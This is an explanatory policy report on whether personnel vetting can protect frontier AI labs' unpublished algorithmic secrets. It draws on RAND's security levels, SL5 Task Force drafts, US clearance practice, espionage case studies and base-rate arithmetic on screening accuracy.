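# Can AI researchers who hold algorithmic secrets be usefully vetted?

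## What is an algorithmic secret, and how does guarding it differ from guarding model weights?

An algorithmic secret is an unpublished technique, design or piece of know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, publish some of what they know about building models and keep the rest to themselves. This knowledge includes which design to use, how to prepare the data, which settings keep a long training run stable, and which promising ideas fail. Model weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the system performs well, and the file that contains them is the finished product. A rival or a foreign government might want to steal either the weights or the secrets.

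Vetting means checking a person's identity, history, finances, contacts and conduct to decide whether to trust them with access to something. An employer or a government can do it once, before the person starts work, or continue for as long as the person has access. Model weights can stay on a server when an employee goes home, but the employee still remembers the techniques they know and can reveal them in conversation. This report asks how much vetting can help protect that kind of information.

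### What counts as an algorithmic secret

Much of the vocabulary comes from the American research organization RAND, where Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extended to methods an approach that RAND had earlier applied to weights. Their term is "algorithmic insight", and it covers any novel technique, method or design know-how that materially improves an AI system's efficiency, performance or ease of deployment. The idea and its working implementation both count. Weights, raw datasets and computing hardware do not, and neither does textbook knowledge unless a company has built it into a proprietary implementation. They sort insights by the stage of a model's life at which they apply:

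- Training-time insights change what a lab trains, or how. An example is the discovery of how best to divide a fixed computing budget between a bigger model and more training data. It turned out that some developers had been building models too large and giving them too little to learn from.
- Post-training insights improve a model after its main training, usually at low cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and further training pushes the model toward the kind they prefer.
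- Inference and deployment insights make a finished model faster, cheaper or better in use. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts text and a large one checks it, which takes less time than having the large model produce every word.

These methods are all public now, since nobody can cite one that is still secret. They give a fair idea of the kind of method a lab might hold back, but not of how much any lab is holding back today.

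The RAND framework rests on expert judgment. In May 2025 the team ran a two-day workshop in San Francisco with 20 experts, ten in person and ten contributing separately, and it also interviewed eight experts. Participants rated how feasible each method of theft would be for attackers at five levels of capability, from an amateur with up to $1,000 to a top-priority state operation with up to $1 billion. The resulting catalog has 44 attack vectors, or distinct ways to obtain an insight. The team carried over 38 from its work on weights and added six, mostly because people can speak, show or remember an insight. The additions include former employees, shoulder surfing, and elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone through seemingly innocent conversation.

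Participants thought that even the weakest class of attacker could exploit former employees, and they ranked human intelligence (bribing, pressuring, befriending or planting people) as the threat of most concern. The group consisted largely of security engineers, security managers and specialists in hardware and human-intelligence attacks, and the team lists only one participant under AI research. The group is therefore better placed to judge how thefts happen than how much a departing researcher could rebuild elsewhere. Its feasibility ratings also don't measure how often thefts occur.

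### Why some secrets are harder to hold than others

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use four properties to describe how exposed a lab's secret is. Size ranges from a tuning trick that takes a few sentences to explain to a custom training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code. Access is the number of staff who need the insight to do their jobs. Medium is where the secret exists, which may be in source code, design documents, slides for management, or only in the minds of the people who worked it out. Observability is how much an outsider can infer from the product. Vetting staff cannot prevent such inference. A subtle training trick may leave no visible trace, but anyone who used a reasoning model could see that it works through a problem at length before answering.

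A secret's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how readily the secret carries over to other models, hardware or tasks. Shelf life, which can be weeks or years, is how long the secret stays valuable before the field moves on or someone else discovers it.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong correlation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the network design that underlies modern language models. Its core idea is compact, and workshop participants said an insight of this kind could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a March 2025 event at the Council on Foreign Relations, the chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic spoke of "$100 million secrets that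 are a few lines of code". Amodei was asking for government help against industrial espionage and gave no example, so the figure is a rough indication. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk by the co-lead of a task force on defending labs against states, also said algorithmic secrets are harder to secure than weights because they can be so compact.

Bulky secrets are harder to carry in memory. Nobody memorizes a whole training pipeline, but an engineer who helped build one remembers the overall design, the settings that mattered and the dead ends. Knowledge of the dead ends may be quite valuable; the scheme the RAND team used to code its workshop notes counts "knowing what does not work" as an insight. According to the same entry, a 30-minute call is enough time to share an insight. The RAND team deliberately did not address how many months of work such a call would save a competitor.

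### One recipe in three forms

Suppose a lab has developed a training recipe, a specific combination of techniques and settings that reaches a given level of capability using much less computing power than competitors need. The recipe is hard to guard in practice because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, it can exist at once as code, internal documentation and knowledge in its developers' heads, and each form can leak in a different way.

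The code is the easiest to defend. The lab can encrypt it, limit repository access to staff who need it for their work, log each access, forbid USB drives and flag unusual transfers. These measures work because a copy of the code has to cross a device or network that the lab controls.

The document can leak in more ways. Someone can paste it into a group chat, print it, leave it on a desk or display it on a screen that faces a window. Labs can respond with sensitivity labels, watermarks, approved channels and clean-desk rules. A lab that expects a serious adversary can also give different readers slightly altered versions, so that a leaked copy can be traced to its source.

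None of these measures protects what a researcher remembers. A researcher can explain the recipe over dinner without moving a file or setting off an alarm, and may not think of it as a disclosure, since former employees often cannot tell which parts of what they know are proprietary. When a researcher leaves, the lab normally closes their accounts, collects their laptop and asks them to confirm that no company data remains on personal accounts. These steps recover or destroy copies, but the exit procedure addresses what the researcher remembers only with a reminder of the nondisclosure agreement.

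That leaves the lab with measures that act on people: choosing who learns the recipe, limiting how much each person learns, binding them by contract, and watching for signs of trouble. Vetting is part of choosing who learns the recipe and, if it continues after hiring, part of watching for trouble. It also has some value for protecting code and documents, because an employee with legitimate access can misuse that access, but the lab has many other ways to protect those and very few to protect a recipe that someone remembers.

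### Weights and secrets side by side

| | Model weights | Algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Where they sit | Files in known places, which a lab can confine to servers | Code, documents, chat logs, slides, laptops and memories |
| Who needs them | Many people use the model; few need to read the whole file | Everyone who applies or improves the method needs at least part of its content |
| How much a thief must carry | Terabytes, for a frontier model | Anything from a sentence to a large body of code |
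| Whether a lab can withdraw access | Yes, until someone makes a copy | Yes for files, no for memory |
| What a thief gains | A working model at once | A better way to build later models |
| What else a thief needs | The model's architecture and computers to run it | Computers for training, data and skilled engineers |

The large size of model weights makes them much easier to defend. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on the rate at which data can leave its systems, which make stealing weights easier to detect because a thief has to move so much data. Suppose a lab caps an outgoing connection at one megabyte per second. A two-terabyte file would take about 23 days to get out, while a three-kilobyte note with the essential settings of a recipe would take three thousandths of a second and look like any other message. Anthropic also listed two-party authorization among its protections for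 weights, meaning that no one can approve certain actions alone. A lab can apply the same rule to a repository of secrets, but not to what a researcher remembers.

Another difference, nearly as important, is that staff can use weights without being able to read them. In its earlier report on weights, RAND (2024) observed that most work with a model does not require free access to the full file, so a lab can let staff run the model through an interface that resists copying. No such interface exists for a method, because an engineer has to understand a method to improve it, and anyone who understands it possesses it. RAND made this point about one kind of method, the model's architecture, which it judged harder to secure than the weights because far more people need the details and because it can leave "in the mind of an engineer".

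This comparison slightly overstates how secure weights are, because it describes what labs can do to protect them, and practice has lagged. Thiergart said in May 2025 that some weights were still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. A lab cannot recall a leaked copy any more than it can recall an idea. Stolen weights can also reveal algorithmic secrets, because a thief can infer part of the architecture from their structure and may learn other innovations too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat protecting insights as an addition to weight security, not a substitute for it.

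Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model immediately, without doing any research of their own. The US NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the Commerce Department, has said that people can run openly released models on their own or rented machines, where others are less likely to notice misuse. A stolen method does nothing by itself, but it is valuable because a lab can apply it to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that if a rival had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it, the rival would have had no new model to deploy, but could have improved every language model it went on to train.

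That benefit goes only to someone with the computing power, data and engineers to use the method, or to someone who can sell it to such a buyer. Stolen weights would be useful to a much wider range of people, including criminals. The likely buyers of a training recipe are other AI developers and the states that back them. This is a problem for vetting because background checks look for ties to hostile parties, while many of the organizations best able to exploit a lab's secrets are ordinary competitors that hire from the same pool of researchers.

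### Who holds the secrets

Access to an algorithmic secret extends beyond the researchers who devise the method. Engineers who make training and deployment efficient need to know a good deal of it, operations and IT staff may handle systems that contain it, and executives see summaries of it when they decide what to fund. One person may know that a method exists and roughly how much it saves, another may know the exact settings for one stage, and a few may know how all the parts work together and why.

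Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with an invented lab. A researcher, Dr. Chen, chooses training data and needs to know how the efficiency of a secret recipe depends on the data mix. In a lab with no internal barriers, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read, and Chen downloads it. In a lab that shares information only as needed, the team that owns the recipe sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data, which is all she needs for her decision. Stricter labs would divide secret information into compartments, each open only to people on a named list, and log every transfer between them. Chen could then do her job knowing only a fragment of the secret information, which would limit what an adversary could gain by recruiting her.

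The scenario is a thought experiment, and real work may divide less neatly. The RAND team concedes, when it describes the strictest separation, that AI researchers often have to combine ideas from several areas. A secret that fits in a few lines also can't be usefully split between people. And someone has to know the whole recipe, which in the scenario includes the colleagues who wrote Chen's summary and anyone who has since left their team.

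## Who has proposed vetting researchers, and what is done now?

However a lab divides up its secrets, a few people will know each one in full. Since 2024 several authors have proposed vetting those people, or the colleagues who handle model weights. Some would leave the vetting to the labs, while others want the government to help. The labs have built up their own security teams, but most public information about those teams comes from the companies themselves or from unnamed sources.

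### Aschenbrenner's proposal

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for vetting in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with basically no background checks and no barriers between teams. He guessed that only dozens of people at a given lab needed to know how to implement any one breakthrough in detail, even if more needed to know the general idea. He wrote that a lab could "vet, silo, and intensively monitor" those few dozen, where siloing means keeping a secret within a small group.

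Aschenbrenner expected security to tighten in two stages. Labs could start by copying the practices of secretive hedge funds, which he thought would probably be enough against ordinary economic espionage. But once China's government made AI secrets a top priority, the labs would need help from their own government, which can vet employees intensely and threaten leakers with prison. At that stage he wanted researchers to hold security clearances (formal government approval to receive classified information), undergo regular integrity tests, work in secure facilities and accept "substantially reduced freedoms to leave". The limits on leaving might protect secrets that people carry in their heads better than the clearances would.

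His description of lab security is a two-year-old account by one former insider, and parts of it rest on rumor. His best argument that labs can keep such secrets is a comparison with quantitative trading firms. People told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor would wipe out their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. This suggests that an organization can protect a secret small enough to pass on in conversation, but the firms' success might be due as much to pay or contracts as to vetting.

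### RAND's levels

The RAND framework by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues is much more detailed. It defines five security levels, one for each class of attacker, and each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. Background checks on staff first appear at level 3. The table lists only what each level adds for staff, but the full framework also covers networks, buildings and suppliers.

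| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it adds for staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Nothing beyond the basic measures for protecting weights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Security training, a set procedure for departures, protection for whistleblowers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Screening of new hires, spot checks, monitoring for unusual behavior on the lab's systems |
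| 4 | Most operations by leading state agencies | Travel rules, reporting of relationships, review of publications, compulsory vacations, searches on leaving secure rooms, remote work only from approved sites |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Government-cleared staff or an equivalent check, no remote work, tighter travel limits, living quarters on site |

At level 3 the lab would use a commercial or government service to screen people in relevant roles, such as researchers who work heavily with secrets and the security staff who guard them. It would also run an insider-risk program to monitor staff for signs of theft, coercion or leaking. The program would include software that learns how each person normally uses the lab's systems and raises an alert when, for example, someone suddenly opens far more files than usual. This software can detect someone copying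 files, but not someone sharing secrets in conversation.

At level 4, a security team would monitor more than computer use, combining building-entry logs with records of travel, unusual meetings and the content of messages. Staff who know the most sensitive secrets would have to disclose every relationship that might expose them to coercion or a conflict of interest, and staff with access to secrets would need approval for international travel. The lab would review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive work. Compulsory vacations help because whoever covers the job may notice misconduct that the usual holder was hiding.

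Level 5 would restrict certain secrets to people within one country's clearance system, such as cleared US persons, and the lab would not routinely share those secrets with foreign staff. This goes further than a stricter background check because it would exclude most foreign researchers regardless of their conduct. Having people live on or next to the site would reduce their contact with outsiders and make them easier to watch.

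The RAND team presented these measures as what a lab would probably need to keep a secret from a given attacker. It did not recommend that any lab adopt them, and left each lab to decide whether the secret was worth the effort. Its experts disagreed about whether the benefits of the stricter measures justified the lost productivity.

The team also had limited faith in vetting. It thought operatives planted by a foreign state were hard to detect even at level 4, and at that level it relied mainly on compartments to limit what any one operative could learn. It described the cleared staff of level 5 as a more direct but still imperfect defense.

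### Grading jobs by access

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that began work in March 2025, wants frontier labs to be able to reach level 5 security by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the group, would require a lab to assign every job one of five sensitivity levels. These differ from RAND's levels, which grade the defenses of a whole organization.

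Everyone would complete a "Private SF-86", a disclosure form modeled on the questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The lab would use whatever sources a private company can lawfully consult. At the two highest levels, it would also interview the employee and people who know them. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, or sooner if someone moved to a more sensitive job or monitoring revealed a problem.

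The employee's obligations also grow with the level. At the lowest level, employees sign a standard nondisclosure agreement and acknowledge the monitoring. From level 3 they must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs, and from level 4 they must also give notice of travel. Restrictions that last after they leave apply only at level 5.

These rules are better suited to protecting weights than algorithmic secrets. A job's level depends on its access to the most capable models and to security-critical infrastructure, and the top level is for custodians of the weights. The Task Force counts research that could help an adversary build comparable models as an asset to protect. But a researcher who knows a whole training recipe and never handles the weights has no obvious place on the scale, so the restrictions on leaving might not apply to them. The Task Force deals with such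 edge cases in a separate document.

Thiergart and colleagues concede that vetting by a private company is "inherently limited", and they leave open whether it can ever be enough against the most capable states. Labs might need classified contracts, shared government information or new legislation. The group thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, among others, but notes that being thanked does not imply endorsement. The two officers' involvement also doesn't mean that either company has adopted the rules.

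In July 2026, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel proposed their own tiers for vetting foreign staff in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. On June 12, the Commerce Department had told Anthropic that it needed a license before any foreign person could use two of its models. Anthropic had no way to screen users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide, including for its own foreign employees, until the department lifted the controls on June 30. According to press reports that Khawam and Schnabel cite, officials had earlier floated barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether.

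Khawam and Schnabel argue that labs should judge people by their contacts and conduct instead, and should check them more closely the more harm their access could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their legal status and of official lists of restricted parties.
- People who query unreleased models, or who test models for dangerous weapons or hacking abilities, would undergo a review of their ties to certain countries, such as regular travel, continuing contacts or business interests.
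- The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face criteria adapted from those the government uses for clearances, including foreign influence and financial vulnerability. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous vetting, meaning automated record checks that go on after approval.

The lab would do all this as part of a technology control plan, its written procedures for who may access export-controlled technology. Here too, people who handle weights or safeguards would get the most scrutiny. Someone who has worked out a valuable training method would probably be placed in the middle tier, and only because the work involves unreleased models.

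State law makes thorough checks awkward for a private employer. Under California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on a candidate must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the candidate request a copy. Khawam and Schnabel cite Senate testimony by Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organization concerned with economic espionage, who said that candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment of themselves. They suggest that federal agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs.

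For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) gathered the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. Vetting adapted to sensitive AI work was among the areas they identified, but participants did not rate it among the ten most important, which included a national deterrence strategy and tamper-resistant hardware for model weights. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* includes personnel security in a proposed national program.

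These proposals are not all independent. Nevo and two colleagues worked on both the RAND framework and the priorities report, the Task Force took its idea of level 5 from RAND, and Khawam and Schnabel cite the Task Force.

### The government's offer

On June 5, 2026, President Trump gave federal agencies a possible role in vetting lab staff. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a 120-day deadline for the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The partnerships "may include" shared threat intelligence, joint security exercises, better protection for data centers and "assisting with personnel vetting".

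Vetting is optional for both sides, since a company can decline a partnership and the agencies can leave vetting out of one. The president also did not define the assistance, which might mean running names through intelligence databases, advising a lab on what to ask, or putting researchers through the full clearance process. The memorandum does not require labs to vet anyone or set a standard for them to meet.

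The 120 days ended on October 3, 2026. No agency or lab appears to have announced a vetting arrangement since then. One could still exist, because the parties might not want to publicize it and the memorandum provides for a classified annex on sensitive matters.

Congress does not seem close to making vetting compulsory either. Members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026 (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). No bill requiring labs to vet their staff appears to have attracted public attention, though a minor provision in a long bill would be easy to miss.

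### What the labs say they do

Anthropic told the Financial Times that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring, according to Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. That description doesn't cover which employees the company vets, what it checks or what would disqualify someone.

Anthropic was more specific about one threat in the securities filing for its stock market listing in November 2026. It wrote that it had been, and expected to go on being, "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure employees. Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so the claim deserves more weight than a press statement, although companies also have a reason to list every risk they can think of. False identities are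 among the simpler things for vetting to catch, but catching them does little to show whether a real researcher will later talk to a rival.

OpenAI told the Financial Times that it takes the protection of its technology, data and people seriously, but the statement, as Constantin quotes it, doesn't mention vetting. In August 2025 the company hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run corporate security, and its board includes Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA. OpenAI also trains staff in counterintelligence, according to The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), including how to recognize a honeypot (an attempt to obtain secrets through seduction).

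Job advertisements give some idea of what the new security staff do. The Chinese business site Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026) described an OpenAI opening for a senior investigator who would piece together evidence from system logs, access records and interviews, and work with law enforcement if necessary. The job required at least eight years' experience and a US security clearance, and offered a base salary of $230,400 to $500,000. In early 2024, OpenAI had asked for only three years' experience in an insider-risk investigator and offered $140,000 to $275,000. The clearance requirement applies to the investigator, not to the researchers they might investigate.

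Google DeepMind appears to have published little about how it vets researchers. In 2024 Aschenbrenner pointed out that the company had rated its security for model weights at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. That rating is old and covers only weights, so it doesn't show how the company now checks the people who know its methods.

### What outsiders have found

The best outside figures are on hiring, compiled by Reuters from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, and reported by Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*. Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026, up to mid-November, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI hired 22, up from nine the year before, and the chipmaker Nvidia hired 16. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

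The growth is large, but the hiring figures don't show how much of the work involves checking a company's own researchers. Huxiu reports that one role advertised at Anthropic involves tracking outside hacking groups, while another involves sensitive interviews as part of work on internal risk. The figures also don't measure how well the teams find leakers.

OpenAI closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", and puts private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different access rules. Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a Menlo Park building that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit. Constantin took these details from the Financial Times, which cited a person familiar with each company's plans. They don't explain how either company decides whom to trust inside.

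Five people familiar with the matter said OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices even before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The story followed OpenAI's disclosure in October 2026 that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Ma reported that the authorities arrested one of the company's engineers, who the Justice Department alleged was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

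After the arrest, researchers cited in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) called for tighter controls on employees' access to sensitive information. Those controls would limit the damage even if a lab had misjudged someone it hired. How often labs misjudge people is unknown. No lab appears to have published an independent audit of its staff vetting, or figures for how many applicants it has rejected on security grounds and how many leaks it has traced.

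## What does vetting examine, and how well does it find people who will leak?

Labs disclose too little about their vetting for outsiders to judge it, but the US government has run a much larger security clearance system for decades. Aftergood reported in *Transforming Security Clearance Policy* (2021) that about 4.2 million people were eligible for access to classified information in fiscal year 2019. Several proposals for labs borrow from this system, so its record gives some idea of what a lab could expect.

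Most of the evidence on vetting's failures comes from PERSEREC, a Defense Department research center founded after a Navy spy ring came to light in 1985. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) covers 150 Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) extends the count to 209 and adds related offenses such as leaks to the press. *The Resource Exfiltration Project* (Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues, 2019) covers 83 people convicted of removing Defense Department material. All three studies use public cases, so they leave out anyone who was never caught. They also describe serious crimes, and a researcher who tells a friend at another lab how to stabilize a training run may behave differently from a spy.

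### How a clearance works

In a RAND guide for applicants, Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues (2026), in *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, set out up to six steps:

1. The applicant receives a conditional job offer and a government agency sponsors them for a clearance. They must be a US citizen.
2. They fill in a detailed questionnaire, which covers matters such as foreign contacts, drug use, arrests and debts, and give fingerprints if the job requires it.
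3. Officials carry out an initial screening and sometimes grant an interim clearance.
4. Investigators compare the answers with records and conduct interviews. They gather evidence but don't make the decision.
5. An adjudicator at the sponsoring agency decides whether the person is eligible.
6. The government enrolls the person in continuous vetting, and they must report certain changes from then on.

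A lab with many foreign researchers could not put its whole staff through this process because of the citizenship rule. Most agencies don't use a polygraph (lie detector), but some intelligence and law enforcement agencies require one for certain jobs.

Adjudicators apply the 13 guidelines in Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which range from allegiance and criminal conduct to alcohol and psychological conditions. Very few facts disqualify someone automatically. Adjudicators weigh the person's whole history, including how serious a problem was, how long ago it happened and whether the person has changed. Dishonesty counts heavily, and hiding past drug use can harm an application more than the drug use itself.

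An eligible person gets access only if their job requires the information and they sign a nondisclosure agreement. According to Aftergood, only about two-thirds of the people eligible in 2019 had access.

### What the guidelines can reveal about a researcher

The foreign influence guideline would probably come up most often at a frontier lab. Applicants must list foreign nationals with whom they have close or continuing contact, if they or their partner are bound to them by affection, influence, common interests or obligation. An adjudicator can learn that a researcher owns part of a business in another country, or has parents there whom its security services might threaten. These facts don't show whether anyone is pressuring the researcher, or how the researcher would respond. Many AI researchers have family abroad for ordinary reasons.

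Foreign ties seem to affect how people become spies. In Herbig and Wiskoff's data, foreign intelligence services recruited two-fifths of the spies who had such ties and only 6% of those who didn't. But everyone in the data was a spy, so it can't show how much more likely a person with foreign ties is to become one.

The check also depends on honest answers. Benjamin Bishop, a military contractor in Hawaii with a Top Secret clearance, gave classified information to a Chinese graduate student he was having an affair with. Herbig recounts that when Bishop had to disclose his foreign contacts, he changed her name on the forms to a masculine version.

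Foreign preference concerns conduct suggesting that someone puts another country's interests first. Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant under SEAD 4, and applicants no longer have to give up a foreign passport, which some departments required before 2017. This guideline is much better at detecting open conduct than private beliefs. Kendall Myers and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years because they admired its revolution. A Cuban intelligence official told Kendall to look for work with access to secrets, and he obtained a Secret and then a Top Secret clearance at the State Department. The couple took no payment, so a financial check would probably have found nothing either.

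Under the financial guideline, adjudicators look for unresolved debt, gambling and reckless spending. A mortgage or student loan that someone is paying on time is rarely a concern. Of the 150 spies, 58 had debts that made them willing to sell information. But money has become a less common motive. Herbig recorded it for 28% of those who began spying after 1990, compared with 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Jaros and colleagues found that the financial guideline was among the guidelines that least often matched an offender's behavior before arrest.

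Frontier researchers are well paid, so few are likely to sell a secret to pay off credit card debt. A closer parallel is a rocket scientist in Herbig and Wiskoff's study who thought his employer underpaid him. He started a company on the side and received more than $600,000 from Japanese firms for versions of classified research. A credit report is unlikely to reveal that kind of ambition before the person has been paid.

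The guideline on handling protected information covers earlier security violations, such as taking documents home, and is the most directly relevant to secrets. Jaros and colleagues found that the ten most common warning signs all fell under this guideline and those on foreign influence, foreign preference and personal conduct. Some of the security violations may have been part of the theft itself, in which case the warning came late. Vetting also finds a violation only if a previous employer noticed it and is willing to report it, so someone who explained a method over dinner would probably have a clean record.

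An adjudicator has little reason to care whether a researcher might take a better-paid job at another American lab, and none of the 13 guidelines covers that.

### When people decide to spy

Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to spy. Most people who spy decide to do so later, when an opportunity coincides with a need or a change in their lives. This is a judgment from case histories, and nobody appears to have published a firm count of how many decided before being cleared and how many decided after.

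But vetting missed some people who were already spying. At least three of the 150 were spying when they applied for a clearance and received one. One of them, James Clark, had belonged to a spy ring for ten years when he applied in 1986, and he lied about two decades of involvement with radical and Communist groups. Other spies kept their clearances when investigators checked them again. James Hall, an Army warrant officer, passed two reinvestigations while selling documents to Soviet and East German intelligence, despite living lavishly and telling conflicting stories about where the money came from.

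At least six people gained or kept a clearance while spying. Herbig and Wiskoff pointed out that officials had designed background investigations to judge reliability, and that catching an active spy requires different questions and methods.

Herbig and Wiskoff also found that the greatest losses came from people who had held positions of trust for some years. A check before hiring can't detect a decision to leak that the person hasn't made yet. This is a serious limitation for a lab, where the people who know most about a training recipe may have spent years developing it. Herbig and Wiskoff recommended moving resources from initial screening to later checks, with random timing and more attention to people who handle the most sensitive information.

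In hindsight, most spies seem to have shown warning signs, but many loyal people also drink too much, fall into debt or get divorced. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of the spies they studied had shown at least one behavior or condition of concern under the guidelines, and 27% had gone through a crisis such as a divorce or bereavement in the months before they spied. They had no comparable figures for cleared employees who never spied, and they cautioned that these signs could not by themselves predict espionage.

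Jaros and colleagues had more success with a method developed to prevent violence, which looks at what people say, what they plan and whether others are worried about them. At least one such sign appeared in 65 of the 83 cases. Nearly a quarter of the offenders had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, and in 32 cases other people had noticed troubling behavior before the arrest. The team thought these signs gave security staff more to act on than the guidelines did. They studied only offenders, so their figures can't be used to estimate how many innocent people would attract the same concern.

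Some people began spying only after they had left the job that gave them access. Of the 62 offenders Herbig identified who held no clearance when they began, ten relied on their memory of classified information. Robert Hoffman, who had spent 20 years in the Navy, wrote documents from memory that could have helped Russia track American submarines. He left them for FBI agents posing as Russian agents. The FBI had become interested in him after he traveled to Belarus and posted about the trip online.

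Herbig and Wiskoff suggested that former staff who had known especially sensitive information have their finances and travel checked for a time, with their permission. Sudden wealth might mean that a former AI researcher had sold secrets, but it might also come from a signing bonus paid by a rival lab.

### What continuous vetting adds

Until recently, the government reinvestigated people with high-level clearances about every five years. Continuous vetting replaces most of that work with regular automated checks of law enforcement and other records. The Defense Department's security agency stopped offering periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting across the government.

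The main gain is that officials may learn of an arrest or deep debt within the normal cycle of checks instead of years later. PERSEREC's work on an early version also suggested it would catch serious problems that the old system missed because people left before their next reinvestigation. But automated checks find only what someone has recorded, so they would have had little chance of finding Bishop's affair.

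There is little evidence on how well the new system finds leakers. *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites the council's statement that all national security personnel are now enrolled. According to the news report *Trusted Workforce 2.0 a mixed bag for agencies, contractors so far*, GAO surveyed 45 departments and agencies and 626 contractors, and most agencies said continuous vetting had helped to reduce risk, save money or bring other benefits. This is evidence that agencies are satisfied, but they may believe they have reduced risk without knowing how many threats they have missed.

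The Performance Accountability Council rated its own work on managing risk "Poor" for the quarter ending in June 2026, because delays in improving continuous vetting had limited its effectiveness. The lack of good measures is an old problem. GAO added the clearance process to its list of high-risk government programs in 2018 partly because the government had no adequate way to assess the quality of investigations.

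### Why rare leakers are hard to find

Even a fairly accurate screening test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is rare. *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the National Research Council's review of the scientific evidence for lie-detector tests, contains the best-known demonstration. The council imagined 10,000 government employees, ten of them spies, and a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The council thought a real polygraph screen would probably be less accurate than this.

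The examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be before someone fails. If they set the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, so only about one in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they require a more suspicious result, only 39 loyal employees fail, but eight of the spies pass and keep their access. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

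The council drew on 57 studies, nearly all of which tested lies about a specific event, such as a mock crime. Screening questions are vaguer, and an employee may not be sure whether a past conversation counts as an unauthorized disclosure. Trained spies may also be able to beat the test. Herbig describes how Cuban intelligence gave Ana Montes practice polygraphs in 1985. She later became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top official on Cuba while spying for the Cubans.

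The same arithmetic applies to any screen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 2,000 researchers know valuable secrets and four of them would leak. A screen that catches 80% of leakers and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else would flag about 203 people, of whom about three would be leakers. The table shows how that result changes with a better screen.

| Screen | Leakers flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who would leak |
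|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 10% | About 3 | About 200 | 1.6% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 10% | 4 | About 200 | 2% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | About 3 | About 20 | 14% |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | About 3 | About 2 | 62% |

Catching every leaker hardly raises the odds that a flagged person is a leaker, because the check still flags the 200 innocent people. Reducing false alarms raises those odds much more. No published evidence suggests that a background check can come close to wrongly flagging only one person in a thousand while still catching most leakers.

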